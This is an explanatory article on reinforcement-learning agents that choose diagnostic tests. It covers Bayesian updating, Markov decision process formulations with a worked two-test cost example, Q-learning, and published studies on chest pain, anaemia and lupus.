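# Reinforcement-learning agents that order diagnostic tests: how they work, how they can fail, and how to validate them

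## What does it mean for a learned agent to order diagnostic tests?

A test-ordering agent is a computer program that starts with a few facts about a patient, picks a test, receives the result, and then either picks another test or commits to a diagnosis. Its test-ordering policy is the rule it uses to make each choice from the information it has so far. In a learned agent, a training algorithm adjusts this rule over many cases until it scores well, instead of a person writing it by hand.

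Such programs are a type of clinical AI agent. In a short review, Ardic (2026) distinguishes these agents from older decision-support software because they plan toward a goal, use tools, and adapt their actions to intermediate results. Ardic also found that most of the evidence on them still comes from technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. Researchers have mostly built and tested test-ordering agents on stored records and simulated patients, so much of the uncertainty about their safety is about how well these results carry over to a clinic.

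### One patient with chest pain

People visit US emergency departments for chest pain about 7.8 million times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation*, a simulation study from 2026. Suppose one of these patients is a 60-year-old man who has had tightness in his chest for an hour. He may be having a heart attack, or he may have a blood clot in the lung, a strained muscle or acid reflux.

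The doctor takes a history and records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. It looks normal, which lowers the suspicion without removing it. The doctor then orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The result is also normal, but the symptoms began only recently. In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a low first value was less reassuring in patients who arrived within three hours of their first symptoms. So the doctor orders a second troponin test, and it comes back normal.

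The doctor could now send him home, but troponin and the ECG, which detect a heart attack, cannot diagnose a badly narrowed artery that has not yet injured the heart. *Clinical Care Delivery in Chest Pain Patients Without an Acute Coronary Syndrome*, from 2025, describes the usual next step, in which clinicians sort the remaining patients by risk and keep those at intermediate or high risk for more tests. A common tool is the HEART score, which combines history, ECG, age, risk factors and the first troponin value. Among patients with a low score, 1.7% had a major cardiac event within six weeks. If the man scores higher, he may get a CT scan of his coronary arteries or a stress test.

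An agent that orders diagnostic tests has to decide which test to order next and when to stop. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, argue that most benchmarks hide the stopping decision because they measure accuracy after a fixed or unlimited number of steps. In their experiment on records of patients with abdominal pain, an agent that decided for itself when to stop diagnosed everyone after an average of 1.53 tests and got 30.8% wrong. Wu and Rus then added a separate stopping rule that could also hand a case over undiagnosed. With this rule, the agent diagnosed 78.8% of patients, got 16.9% of those wrong, and used an average of 0.68 tests. Some of that gain presumably comes from handing over the harder cases, and the researchers had already looked at the 367 episodes behind these figures. Still, the agent's built-in stop score was little better than chance at detecting when a diagnosis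 would be wrong (0.552, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### How a result changes a probability

Both decisions rest on probability. The prior probability is the chance that the patient has the disease before the test, and the posterior probability is the chance after the result. Two properties of the test connect them. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Bayes' rule puts these together for a positive result:

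posterior = (sensitivity × prior) ÷ [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

Doudesis and colleagues checked their model on a cohort of 10,286 patients with a possible heart attack, of whom 1,299 (12.6%) had one. At the standard cut-off, the first troponin test had a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of 93.4%. So out of 1,000 such patients, 126 have a heart attack, and 100 of them have a raised result. Of the 874 who do not, 57 also have a raised result. The posterior probability of a heart attack after a raised result is therefore 64% (100 out of 157). For a patient whose result is not raised, the probability falls from 12.6% to about 3%.

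The same result implies a lower probability of a heart attack in a population where heart attacks are less common. Doudesis and colleagues also looked at a US cohort in which only 4% of patients had a heart attack. If the test's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same there, a raised troponin would put the probability at about one in three.

In a diagnostic work-up, the posterior after each test becomes the prior for the next. Simply multiplying the updates together can overstate the evidence, because results may be related. Two troponin samples taken close together can both miss the same early heart attack, so the second adds less than the first. Testing can stop once the probability is low or high enough to act on. Doudesis and colleagues built this rule into CoDE-ACS, which turns troponin and about a dozen other facts into a score from 0 to 100. A score under 3 means a low probability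 of a heart attack, 61 or more means a high one, and anything between leads to another troponin test. After the first sample, 71% of patients had a low or high score, and about 13% were still in the middle after the second. The developers fixed both the thresholds and the next test, which is always troponin, whereas a test-ordering agent has to choose among many tests and decide when to stop.

### Too many tests and too few

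An extra test can do harm because, by Bayes' rule, most positive results can be false when the disease is rare among the people tested. If doctors give the same troponin test to 1,000 people of whom only 10 are having a heart attack, it will flag 8 of those 10 along with 65 others. That makes 65 of the 73 positive results false, and each may lead to an unnecessary scan, night in hospital or drug. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Automated Recommendation System for Clinical Laboratory Tests* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists wrong diagnoses and unwarranted interventions among the harms of over-ordering, along with needless blood draws and cost.

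Over-ordering is common. *'Communication Is Crucial'*, a 2026 study of emergency patients' expectations, cites estimates of low-value testing that range from 30% of certain imaging tests across Canadian emergency departments to 50% of certain laboratory tests at one Australian department. *Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* (2025) concluded that one cardiology department could safely cut troponin tests by nearly half and other laboratory tests by about 80%.

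Yet doctors also fail to order tests that patients need. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients in five Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52. Harm followed in 43 of those 52 cases. In 31 of the 52, clinicians had failed to order a needed test or had ordered it late. In one case, doctors had paused a patient's blood thinner before a bowel procedure, and the patient developed sharp chest pain and low oxygen. A chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, so the team watched and waited. Later that day the patient collapsed, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. This is an example of premature commitment, which means choosing a course of action before obtaining the findings needed to support it.

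Whether a test was needed is a matter of judgement. The two reviewers in the Swiss study initially disagreed about 48 patients, and after discussion they classified 32 of those cases as errors. Anyone who wants to train a program on correct test orders faces the same difficulty.

### Learning from reward

With reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to order tests without anyone labelling each order as right or wrong. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (2025) contrasts this method with ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels that people have supplied. In reinforcement learning, the program has no such labels and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

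The agent is the program that makes the choices. The environment is everything that responds to those choices, here the patient and the hospital or a stand-in for both. An episode is one run from the first complaint to the final decision. The reward is a number that scores what happened, usually credit for a correct diagnosis minus a penalty for the tests. Early in training, the agent's choices are close to random. The algorithm then makes choices that led to high scores more likely and other choices less likely, so the policy is learned over many episodes rather than written by hand. Much of the reward may arrive only at the end, so the algorithm also has to estimate which earlier choices led to it.

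Episodes can be long. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), each episode follows a real published case and typically takes 20 or 30 decisions. The agent can choose among 21 physical examinations, 42 diagnostic tests and consultations with eight specialist departments. It ends the episode by giving a diagnosis or deferring to a human.

Researchers cannot let an untrained agent experiment on the man with chest pain, so they use one of two substitutes. One is a simulator, which can answer any question as often as training requires, but its answers are only as good as the simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), the agent begins with an incomplete case, requests individual findings, gets fixed answers from a program, and eventually commits to a clinical action. The paper presents these environments as a way to show how training changes information gathering, not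 as clinical validation.

The other substitute is stored data from past patients. These data are real, but they include results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If the man never had a CT scan, no record shows what it would have found. *Rise of the Machines* (Cadamuro, 2021) describes a reinforcement-learning system that Cheng and colleagues built from intensive-care records. They estimated that it would reduce laboratory orders by 27–44% and place them one to four hours earlier than clinicians had. These estimates come from a retrospective analysis, not from patients whose tests the system chose.

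### Imitation, reward and prompting

A list of recommended tests could come from a policy trained by reward, a language model following written instructions, or a model that predicts what doctors usually order. A reader cannot tell which from the list alone, and little of the evidence about one kind of system applies to the others.

A developer can instruct a general-purpose language model to ask for one finding at a time and to commit to a diagnosis when it is ready. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which Nori and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this format, with agents requesting findings and tests step by step before they give a diagnosis. The model's makers may well have used reinforcement learning in its general training, but prompting alone involves no training loop that penalizes the model for a needless scan. If it orders too many, the developer rewrites the instructions. *Safe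 Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* examines what it presents as a complementary question, whether reward training can build good information gathering into the policy itself and when that training makes it worse.

In imitation, by contrast, the developer hides the tests that doctors ordered in past cases and trains a model to guess them. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) did this with the records of 57,624 patients. About 32% of the network's suggestions matched what clinicians went on to order, compared with 15% for the hospital's existing order templates, and both caught just under half of the actual orders. The comparison did not assess whether patients needed the tests.

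### Why agreement with past orders is weak evidence

The largest dataset for imitation comes from Taiwan. Islam, Poly and colleagues (2021), in *Deep into Laboratory*, used a year of national insurance records, which included 1,463,837 prescriptions for 530,050 patients and covered 315 kinds of laboratory test. Their neural network used each patient's age, sex, diagnoses and drugs to predict which of these tests the doctor had ordered.

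They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the doctor ordered the test than to one where the doctor did not. The AUROC was 0.94 when averaged over the tests and 0.98 when all patients and tests were pooled. The pooled figure somewhat overstates how good a model is, because a program can do well on it just by ranking common tests above rare ones. An earlier version of the work, confined to cardiology and 35 tests, had reached 0.76 averaged and 0.87 pooled. At its most permissive setting, that version suggested 99% of the tests the doctors ordered, but only 24% of its suggestions were tests the doctors had ordered.

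The 2021 model's predictions are impressive, but they do not support Islam and colleagues' conclusion that it can reduce over- and under-use of tests. The model was trained to predict whatever the doctor ordered. In their introduction, they describe laboratory tests as frequently overused, misused and underused, and the training data include those same habits. If doctors order a needless clotting test for a third of their patients, a model that imitates them perfectly will recommend it for the same third and score 1.0.

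The researchers did not count disagreement with the doctor against the model either. For one patient, an 80-year-old man, the model reproduced all 12 of the physician's orders, and the researchers took this as a success. For a second patient, it suggested two extra tests, and they found credible reasons for both. If matching the doctor is a success and extra tests can be justified afterward, it is hard to see what would count as a wrong recommendation.

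The set-up also leaves out most of the diagnostic problem. The 80-year-old's listed conditions already included an acute heart attack, whereas the man in the emergency department needs his doctor to find out whether he is having one. The model receives no test results and does not account for the order of events, so it cannot use the result of one test to choose the next. Because the researchers kept only prescriptions with at least one laboratory test, the model also had no examples from which to learn when to order none.

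High agreement is also a reason for caution because much ordering is habit. Valko and Hauskrecht (2026), in *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions*, studied 4,486 heart-surgery patients (the paper appeared online in 2026, but its newest reference dates from 2008). When they predicted an order from the history of the same test, the most useful kind of information was the time since that test was last ordered. They attributed this to staff routinely repeating many tests on a schedule. For blood glucose, a single feature gave an AUROC of 0.875, and the best 30 features raised it only to 0.877. Routine orders are thus easy to predict, but they are also the orders that the cardiology department could apparently have cut so deeply, so a model may get part of its high score from the tests that did the least good.

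Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) wrote in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health records measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that a model trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Cadamuro similarly notes that the diagnoses people enter as training labels may be wrong. To judge whether an order was right, a researcher would need to know what the test showed, whether it changed the patient's care, and how the patient fared afterwards, but Islam and colleagues used none of this information.

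## How is a diagnostic work-up written as a Markov decision process?

If agreement with past orders cannot show that an order was right, a developer has to score orders by their consequences. This requires a model of where each order can lead and how good or bad each outcome is. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents step-by-step decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It assumes that the current state contains all the relevant information from the past.

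This section follows the Markov decision process for diagnosis set out in *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2011; first appeared in 2005). The goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost of tests and wrong diagnoses. Recent work on language-model agents uses nearly the same parts. For example, *CDPR* (2026) defines the state as the patient's initial findings plus a list of examinations and their results, and divides the actions into examinations and diagnoses.

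### States, actions and costs

The state is the set of results seen so far. For the man with chest pain, after his first blood test, it is {ECG = normal, troponin = normal}. The set has no CT result because he has not had a CT scan. Before any test, the set is empty.

A computer program usually needs an input of fixed length, so developers add a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which results are known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) multiply the full row of results by the mask, which sets every unseen result to zero. Because a measured value could also be zero, they also give the mask to the part of the program that picks the next test. In *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for a Rare Disease Diagnostic Task*, which deals with prenatal ultrasound, Besson, Allassonnière and colleagues (2018) code each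 of 220 symptoms as present, absent or not yet observed. Both methods let the agent tell a normal result from a missing one.

The agent's actions are ordering a test, which reveals a result, and naming a disease, which ends the episode. Laboratories often run several tests together, so in Yu and colleagues' model the agent orders whole panels. One of their tasks has 39 tests grouped into six panels.

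The transition probabilities specify how likely each possible next state is. If the agent orders test x in state s, it moves to a state that adds the result v to s, with probability P(x = v | s). This probability depends on the earlier results. For instance, a raised troponin is more likely in a patient whose ECG is abnormal. A diagnosis always leads to a terminal state, where there are no further actions or costs.

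Each test x has a cost C(x). Each diagnosis k has a misdiagnosis cost MC(k, y), which depends on the patient's actual disease y and may differ between a missed disease and a false alarm. The agent does not know y, so Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich leave it out of the state and average the misdiagnosis cost over the possible diseases, weighting each by its probability given the results so far.

Reinforcement-learning papers usually negate these costs and call them rewards. *AFABench* (2025) is a benchmark for active feature acquisition, which means choosing which costly inputs to obtain before making a prediction. Its reward is −αc for acquiring a feature that costs c, and minus the prediction error for stopping. The number α sets how heavily test costs weigh against errors.

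Two policies that make the same diagnoses can differ in value because value includes costs. In an example from Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, a policy for diabetes measures body mass index first, at a cost of 1, and orders an insulin test, at 22.78, only if the index is large. Its expected total cost is 28.99. Another policy makes the same diagnoses but starts with the insulin test, and its expected total cost is 40.14. Both misdiagnose 19% of patients, so comparing their accuracy would show no difference.

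### Why the order of past results does not matter

A state has the Markov property if knowing how the agent got there would not improve any prediction about what comes next. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich ensure this by assuming that the patient's true disease and the result of every possible test are set at random before the episode starts and never change. A test only reveals one of these results. Doing an ECG before or after the troponin test therefore gives the same pair of results, so the state only needs to contain the set of results so far, without their order or timing.

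The man in the emergency department does not quite fit this model, because his troponin level changes over time. That is why his doctor repeats the test.

### The Bellman equation

An MDP's solution is a policy that gives the best action in every state. To find it, one computes the value V(s) of each state, which here is the lowest expected cost still to come. The Bellman equation defines this value through the values of the states that can follow:

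V(s) = the smaller of D(s) and T(s)

D(s) = min over diagnoses k of Σ P(y | s) × MC(k, y), summed over diseases y

T(s) = min over remaining tests x of [C(x) + Σ P(x = v | s) × V(s with x = v added)], summed over results v

D(s) is the expected cost of stopping now with the best available diagnosis. T(s) is the expected cost of ordering the best remaining test and then acting as well as possible after each result. The agent should stop when D(s) is no larger than T(s). The terminal state has a value of zero, and the work-up must end once every test has been ordered, so the calculation can start at the end and work backwards.

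### A two-test example

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Missing it carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm carries a penalty of 10, and a correct diagnosis carries none. Test A carries a penalty of 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Test B carries a penalty of 3 and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. The two test results are independent given the patient's disease status.

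The agent makes its last decision, the diagnosis, after both tests. If p is the probability of disease, the expected cost is 100p for calling the patient healthy and 10(1 − p) for calling the patient diseased. The two are equal at p = 1/11, so the agent should diagnose the disease whenever p is above about 9.1%. It should therefore diagnose the disease after two positive results, when p is 96%, and call the patient healthy if A is positive and B negative, when p is 2.5%.

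One step earlier, the agent has only the result of A. If A is positive, as it is in 27% of patients, p is 33%. Diagnosing the disease at once would then have an expected cost of 6.67. Ordering B costs 3 and leaves an expected misdiagnosis cost of 1.80, for a total of 4.80, so the agent should order B. If A is negative, p is 1.4% and the expected cost of stopping is 1.37. The agent should stop, because B alone would cost more than that.

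At the start, then, the expected cost of beginning with A is 1 + 0.27 × 4.80 + 0.73 × 1.37, or about 3.30.

If the agent starts with B instead, a positive result puts p at 84%, and a negative A would then lower it only to 40%, still far above 9.1%. A negative B puts p at 0.6%, and a positive A would then raise it only to 2.5%. Test A cannot change the diagnosis in either case, so the agent should stop after B, for an expected cost of 3.68. With no test, the better choice is to treat everyone as diseased, for an expected cost of 9.0.

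| Policy | Tests | Missed disease | False alarms | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, diagnose disease | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 3.80 |
| B alone | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 3.68 |
| A, then B only if A is positive | 1.81 | 1.45 | 0.04 | 3.30 |

A followed by B has the lowest total cost, but it misses more disease than B alone. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, A followed by B misses 14.5 cases on average, while B alone misses 5. The savings on tests and false alarms outweigh the extra misses, though a higher penalty for a miss could reverse that.

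### What a test result is worth

The value of information is how much a test result is expected to improve the final decision, before subtracting the test's cost. In the example, the expected misdiagnosis cost is 9.0 without a test, 2.8 after A and 0.68 after B, so the value of information is 6.2 for A and 8.32 for B. Once the result of B is known, the value of A is zero because no result of A would change the diagnosis.

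Definitions of the value of information vary slightly. *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search* (Bayer-Zubek, 2012), the shorter forerunner of the paper with Dietterich, defines it as net of the test's cost. By that definition, A scores 5.2 and B scores 5.32.

A simple rule based on these figures is to order the test with the largest net value, look at the result, and repeat until no test is worth its cost. This one-step rule needs far less computation than solving the full Bellman equation, but it gives the wrong answer in the example. It selects B, after which A is not worth ordering, and the expected cost is 3.68 instead of 3.30. The rule doesn't account for the option of starting with a cheap test and ordering the better one only if the cheap one is positive.

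The rule can also stop too early. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, point out that two test results can each be almost uninformative alone but settle the question together. A rule that values one test at a time would order neither test.

How much planning ahead matters depends on the data. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich compared several methods on five medical data sets, and a version of the one-step rule scored best on two and worst on two others. Aronsson and colleagues report that one-step methods often do very well on common data sets, in many cases better than reinforcement learning, but do worse on artificial data built to require planning ahead. A developer who trains a more elaborate agent should therefore first check whether the one-step rule does just as well.

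### Why exact solutions give way to learning

The two-test example has ten states, few enough to solve by hand. N tests with V possible results each give (V + 1)^N + 1 states, because each test is either unseen or has one of V results, and the terminal state adds one. Ten tests with two results each give 59,050 states, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Besson and colleagues use 220 symptoms, which can be combined in roughly 10^105 ways.

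Despite these numbers, Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich handled problems with up to 22 tests, and even their slowest set-up finished in under 1,000 seconds. They used a search method called AO*, which keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's cost and ignores an action once a known alternative is cheaper than that estimate. Their small data sets helped, since the search had to consider only combinations of results that occurred in the training records.

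The small data sets also led to overfitting: a policy can be optimal for the patients in the records but poor for new ones. After several tests, only a handful of past patients share the same results, so the probabilities are estimated from very few cases. In one run, the policy kept improving on the training records but got worse on other patients after 350 steps of the search. The researchers reduced overfitting by smoothing the probabilities and dropping branches when there was no clear evidence in the data that they were better.

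More data would improve the probabilities but not remove the computing problem. Aronsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best sequence of tests is intractable in general, even when every probability is known. Developers of larger systems therefore approximate it by training a neural network that takes the results and the mask as input and estimates either the value of each action or the best action directly. The network can then produce an answer for combinations that were not in its training data. But Besson and colleagues found that a standard deep reinforcement-learning method could not handle their full problem, so they split it into 220 smaller ones, each starting from a different first symptom.

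They also used a different stopping rule. They considered a missed fetal disease so much worse than another minute of ultrasound that they set no numerical penalty for a wrong diagnosis. Their agent receives a penalty of 1 for each symptom it checks and continues until its uncertainty about the disease falls below a threshold. Physicians can help set this threshold by looking at sample cases where the program would stop. The drawback of this simple rule is that entropy, their measure of uncertainty, counts doubt between two harmless conditions as much as doubt between a harmless and a fatal one.

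### When the disease is a hidden state

Many papers describe the same work-up as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the true state, here the patient's condition, and has to infer it from observations. The agent works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible condition. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule after each result, as the doctor updated the estimate of a heart attack after each troponin test. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, takes the probabilities for this update from each test's sensitivity and specificity.

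For the basic problem, the two descriptions are equivalent. Aronsson and colleagues explain that the results seen so far are the agent's entire history and determine the belief. An agent that decides from the results can therefore do as well as one that decides from the belief.

The belief is more convenient when test results are independent given the disease, because the agent then needs only the belief and a list of the tests already done, not their individual results. In the two-test example, the belief is the single number p. If B is the only test left, ordering it and acting on the result has an expected cost of 3 + 5p + 0.2(1 − p). Without B, the expected cost is 100p for calling the patient healthy and 10(1 − p) for calling the patient diseased. B is therefore worth ordering when p lies between about 3.4% and 46%. Below that range the agent should call the patient healthy, and above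 it diseased. The heart-attack score described earlier used similar cut-offs, but here they follow from the costs.

*SCOPE-AD* (2026) uses beliefs to choose tests for Alzheimer's disease. The possible conditions are normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's, and the model takes their order into account. *MedExAgent* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP to train a language model that can question a patient, order an examination or give a diagnosis at any step. The hidden state is the patient's disease, and the answers and examination results are observations that may be wrong. The agent chooses each action from the conversation alone. It does not compute a belief with Bayes' rule, and any estimate it forms of the disease stays inside the network.

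### Questions first, then tests

Doctors normally talk to the patient and then order several tests together, rather than waiting for each blood result before ordering the next test. In *Effective Medical Test Suggestions Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) built this pattern into what they call a stage-wise MDP, partly to spare patients repeated trips to the hospital.

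Their agent starts with the patient's demographic details and one symptom. It asks about other symptoms one at a time, and each answer can influence the next question. When it has asked enough, it either moves to the test stage or goes straight to a diagnosis. In the test stage it picks a whole set of tests, receives all the results together and must then name a disease. The state includes a label for the current stage, which limits the available actions. This leaves fewer possible sequences to explore, which makes training easier.

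An agent that chooses a set of tests can face a very large number of options, because twenty tests can form more than a million different sets. Chen and colleagues avoid listing every set by using a network that gives each test its own probability of inclusion, so the number of outputs grows only linearly with the number of tests.

The drawback is that the agent gets only one round of tests, so it cannot order a CT scan in response to a surprising blood result. In the two-test example, an agent limited to one round would do best by ordering B alone, at a cost of 3.68, and would lose the saving from looking at A first. Ordering both tests for everyone would cost 4.68.

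### What the usual model assumes

Some limits of the basic model are easy to remove. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich note that, without adding a state, the model can let a test's cost depend on the tests already done, let misdiagnosis costs vary between patients, and include any number of diseases. The common assumption that a patient has only one disease can also be relaxed, although the list of possible diagnoses then has to include combinations. The assumptions below are harder to drop because they affect what the state has to contain.

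The basic model assumes that results are immediate, so the agent sees each one before it chooses again. *Cost-Sensitive Classification* considers the case where results take a day. When the doctor reaches the first delayed test, they must also order every other test that might be needed later, because they will have no chance to order more. It therefore makes sense to ask questions and do quick tests first.

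If the patient can wait or come back, the model must include a list of pending tests, when each was ordered, an action for waiting and a penalty for delay. Suppose that a second round of testing in the two-test example adds a delay penalty w. This applies only to the 27% of patients with a positive A, so starting with A remains the best policy until w reaches about 1.4, above which B alone is better.

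*DECIDE-Lab* models delay with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The discount can represent the harm of late treatment or the chance that the patient never returns. It discourages delay if a correct diagnosis earns a positive reward. In a model with only costs, like the two-test example, discounting would encourage delay, because a cost would shrink the later it came.

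**The basic model assumes that repeating a test gives the same result**, so an agent never has reason to repeat one. Tests can still be imperfect, and test B misses 5% of the patients who have the disease. To drop this assumption about repeats, the developer has to allow them, keep every result in the state and specify how often each kind of error occurs. Without a limit on repeats, the number of states becomes infinite.

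Patients' answers are uncertain too. Gao and colleagues cite a study of 5,900 patients in which what patients reported fully matched their health records in only 5.5% of cases. In their training environment, they add seven kinds of error to patients' answers and three to examination results, each with a fixed probability. This exposes the agent to unreliable information during training, but the benefit in practice depends on whether real errors resemble the simulated ones.

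**Tests do no harm.** A developer can relax this assumption by adding a test's average harm to its cost. If test A caused a complication with a cost of 500 in one patient out of 1,000, its cost would rise from 1 to 1.5, and B alone would become the best choice. Gao and colleagues rate each examination from 1 to 3 for money and from 1 to 3 for discomfort, then add the two, so a cheap, invasive procedure can get the same score as an expensive, painless one. Any single score requires a judgement about how to weigh money against harm, and Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich state that their model needs all costs on one numerical scale.

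A penalty for each test is not enough when a test can change the patient's condition. If a biopsy causes bleeding, for example, later blood counts will be different and the patient may need treatment. The hidden state must then include the patient's physical condition, and the model needs probabilities for how each test changes it. The order of tests also starts to matter. Evaluation from past records often assumes that tests do not themselves change the patient's condition, which is called the "no direct effect" assumption.

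Gao and colleagues assume that the disease does not change during the episode. *Towards Cost Sensitive Decision Making* (2024) more carefully requires, for its own model, that the time taken to obtain information be negligible compared with how quickly the patient changes. This condition may be reasonable for an inherited disorder, but it is doubtful for a heart attack.

To allow for change in the disease, the state has to record when each result was obtained, and the model needs probabilities for how the disease develops between decisions. The same test done at two different times then counts as two sources of information. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses this approach, with candidate diseases that evolve during the work-up and a limit on the total cost of reaching a diagnosis. Aronsson and colleagues add that the objective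 often changes too, because an early correct answer is worth more than a late one.

**This formulation assumes that the recorded diagnosis is true.** The misdiagnosis cost depends on whether the agent's answer matches y, the patient's real disease, but the training set contains only the recorded diagnosis, which may be wrong. To drop this assumption, the developer has to treat the true and recorded diseases as separate variables and estimate how often they differ. That estimate has to come from later follow-up, a better test or expert review, because the records alone cannot provide it.

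In the two-test example, suppose the hospital gave everyone test B and recorded the disease whenever B was positive. B would appear error-free in those records, so ordering it for everyone would seem to cost exactly 3.00, while starting with A would seem to cost 4.00. An agent trained on the records would order B for every patient. The true expected cost of that policy is 3.68, against 3.30 for starting with A, and no amount of extra data from the same hospital would correct these estimates.

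## How are test-ordering policies learned from tables of results?

An agent can learn to order tests from a table of past patients instead of in a clinic. Each row holds one patient's test results and recorded diagnosis, and a program hides both at the start of an episode. The program reveals each result when the agent orders that test. Once the agent names a disease, the program compares it with the recorded diagnosis. The agent can train on the same patient many times and try different tests each time, as long as the table contains those results.

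### Deep Q-learning

The Bellman equation in the previous section gives a value V(s) to each state. Q-learning, a standard way to learn a policy by trial and error, gives a value to each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then always chooses the best action. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

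At first the Q-values are arbitrary. After each action, the algorithm corrects the one it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. γ is the discount factor described earlier, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the Q-value of a ferritin test is 0.50, ordering the test gives a reward of −0.05, and the best action afterwards has a Q-value of 0.80. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate of the test's value is −0.05 + 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.74. If η is 0.1, the Q-value moves a tenth of the way toward this estimate, to about 0.52. Over many episodes, these updates carry the reward for a correct diagnosis back to the Q-values of the tests that led to it.

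A full list of Q-values would be far too long, so a deep Q-network estimates them with a neural network. Training can be unstable because each update also shifts the target the network is learning to match. The usual fixes are to compute the target with an older copy of the network and to store past steps in a buffer for reuse. The agent also sometimes takes a random action, so that it keeps trying tests that currently have low Q-values.

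### Learned pathways for anaemia and lupus

*Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet, 2023) applied this method to anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. Anaemia has several causes, which doctors tell apart mainly with blood tests. The researchers generated 70,000 artificial patients with 17 features and labelled them with a decision tree adapted from the medical literature, so every patient had a known correct diagnosis.

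The state is a row of 17 numbers, with −1 for every result the agent has not yet seen. These blood results are never negative, so the −1s serve the same purpose as the mask described earlier. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one. It also receives −1 if it orders the same test twice, which ends the episode. There is no penalty for ordering a new test, even an unnecessary one.

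The best network diagnosed 96.6% of the test patients correctly and took an average of 4.6 actions. Accuracy depended heavily on details of the training method. A basic deep Q-network averaged 89.3%, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points across ten runs. All four versions of the network did better when training reused the more important past steps more often. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps instead of learning Q-values, reached 25.6%, compared with 12.3% for an agent that acted at random.

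Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, studied lupus, an autoimmune disease, as well as anaemia. The correct diagnosis came from a points system in which a patient has lupus if a blood test finds antinuclear antibodies and the other findings add up to at least 10 points. Lupus has more findings to check than anaemia, so the researchers penalised each new finding the agent checked and varied the size of the penalty. Larger penalties led to shorter pathways and lower accuracy. At one setting, the version selected for accuracy alone got 98.4% of diagnoses right with an average of 14.4 actions, while the version selected for both accuracy and low penalties got 96.4% right with 9.6.

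One of these shorter-pathway models made most of its errors by stopping too early. It missed 130 patients with lupus, mainly because it stopped before checking findings that would have taken them past 10 points. It also diagnosed lupus in some patients after two positive antibody tests, which are not enough for 10 points. A penalty on every step makes such errors more likely, because the agent earns slightly more reward each time it stops early and is right.

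Muyama and colleagues also added errors and missing values to the training data. When trained on data with both, the deep Q-networks performed better at diagnosing anaemia than the ordinary classifiers, including a decision tree. All the models were still evaluated on patients with clean data.

### From artificial to real patients

Muyama, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis*, tried the method on the records of 1,127 patients at a Paris hospital. They took the diagnoses from billing-style disease codes and from a program that searched clinical notes for names of anaemias. In a check of 100 notes, 86% of the program's matches were correct, so some of the labels are probably wrong. The paper describes a penalty of about 0.05 for each new test, but the algorithm in its appendix doesn't include one.

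On a new set of artificial patients, the agent was 99% accurate, and its mistakes were mostly in borderline cases. For example, it checked haemoglobin, red-cell size and folate, then diagnosed a vitamin deficiency in patients whose folate was almost exactly at the cut-off. On real patients, the best agent was 77.2% accurate. The researchers had trained it on the artificial patients and then fine-tuned it on real ones.

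| Method, tested on real patients | Accuracy | F1, averaged over diagnoses | Actions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's decision tree | 57.0% | 27.9 | 3.2 |
| Decision tree trained on real records | 81.9% | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 57.3 | uses all results |
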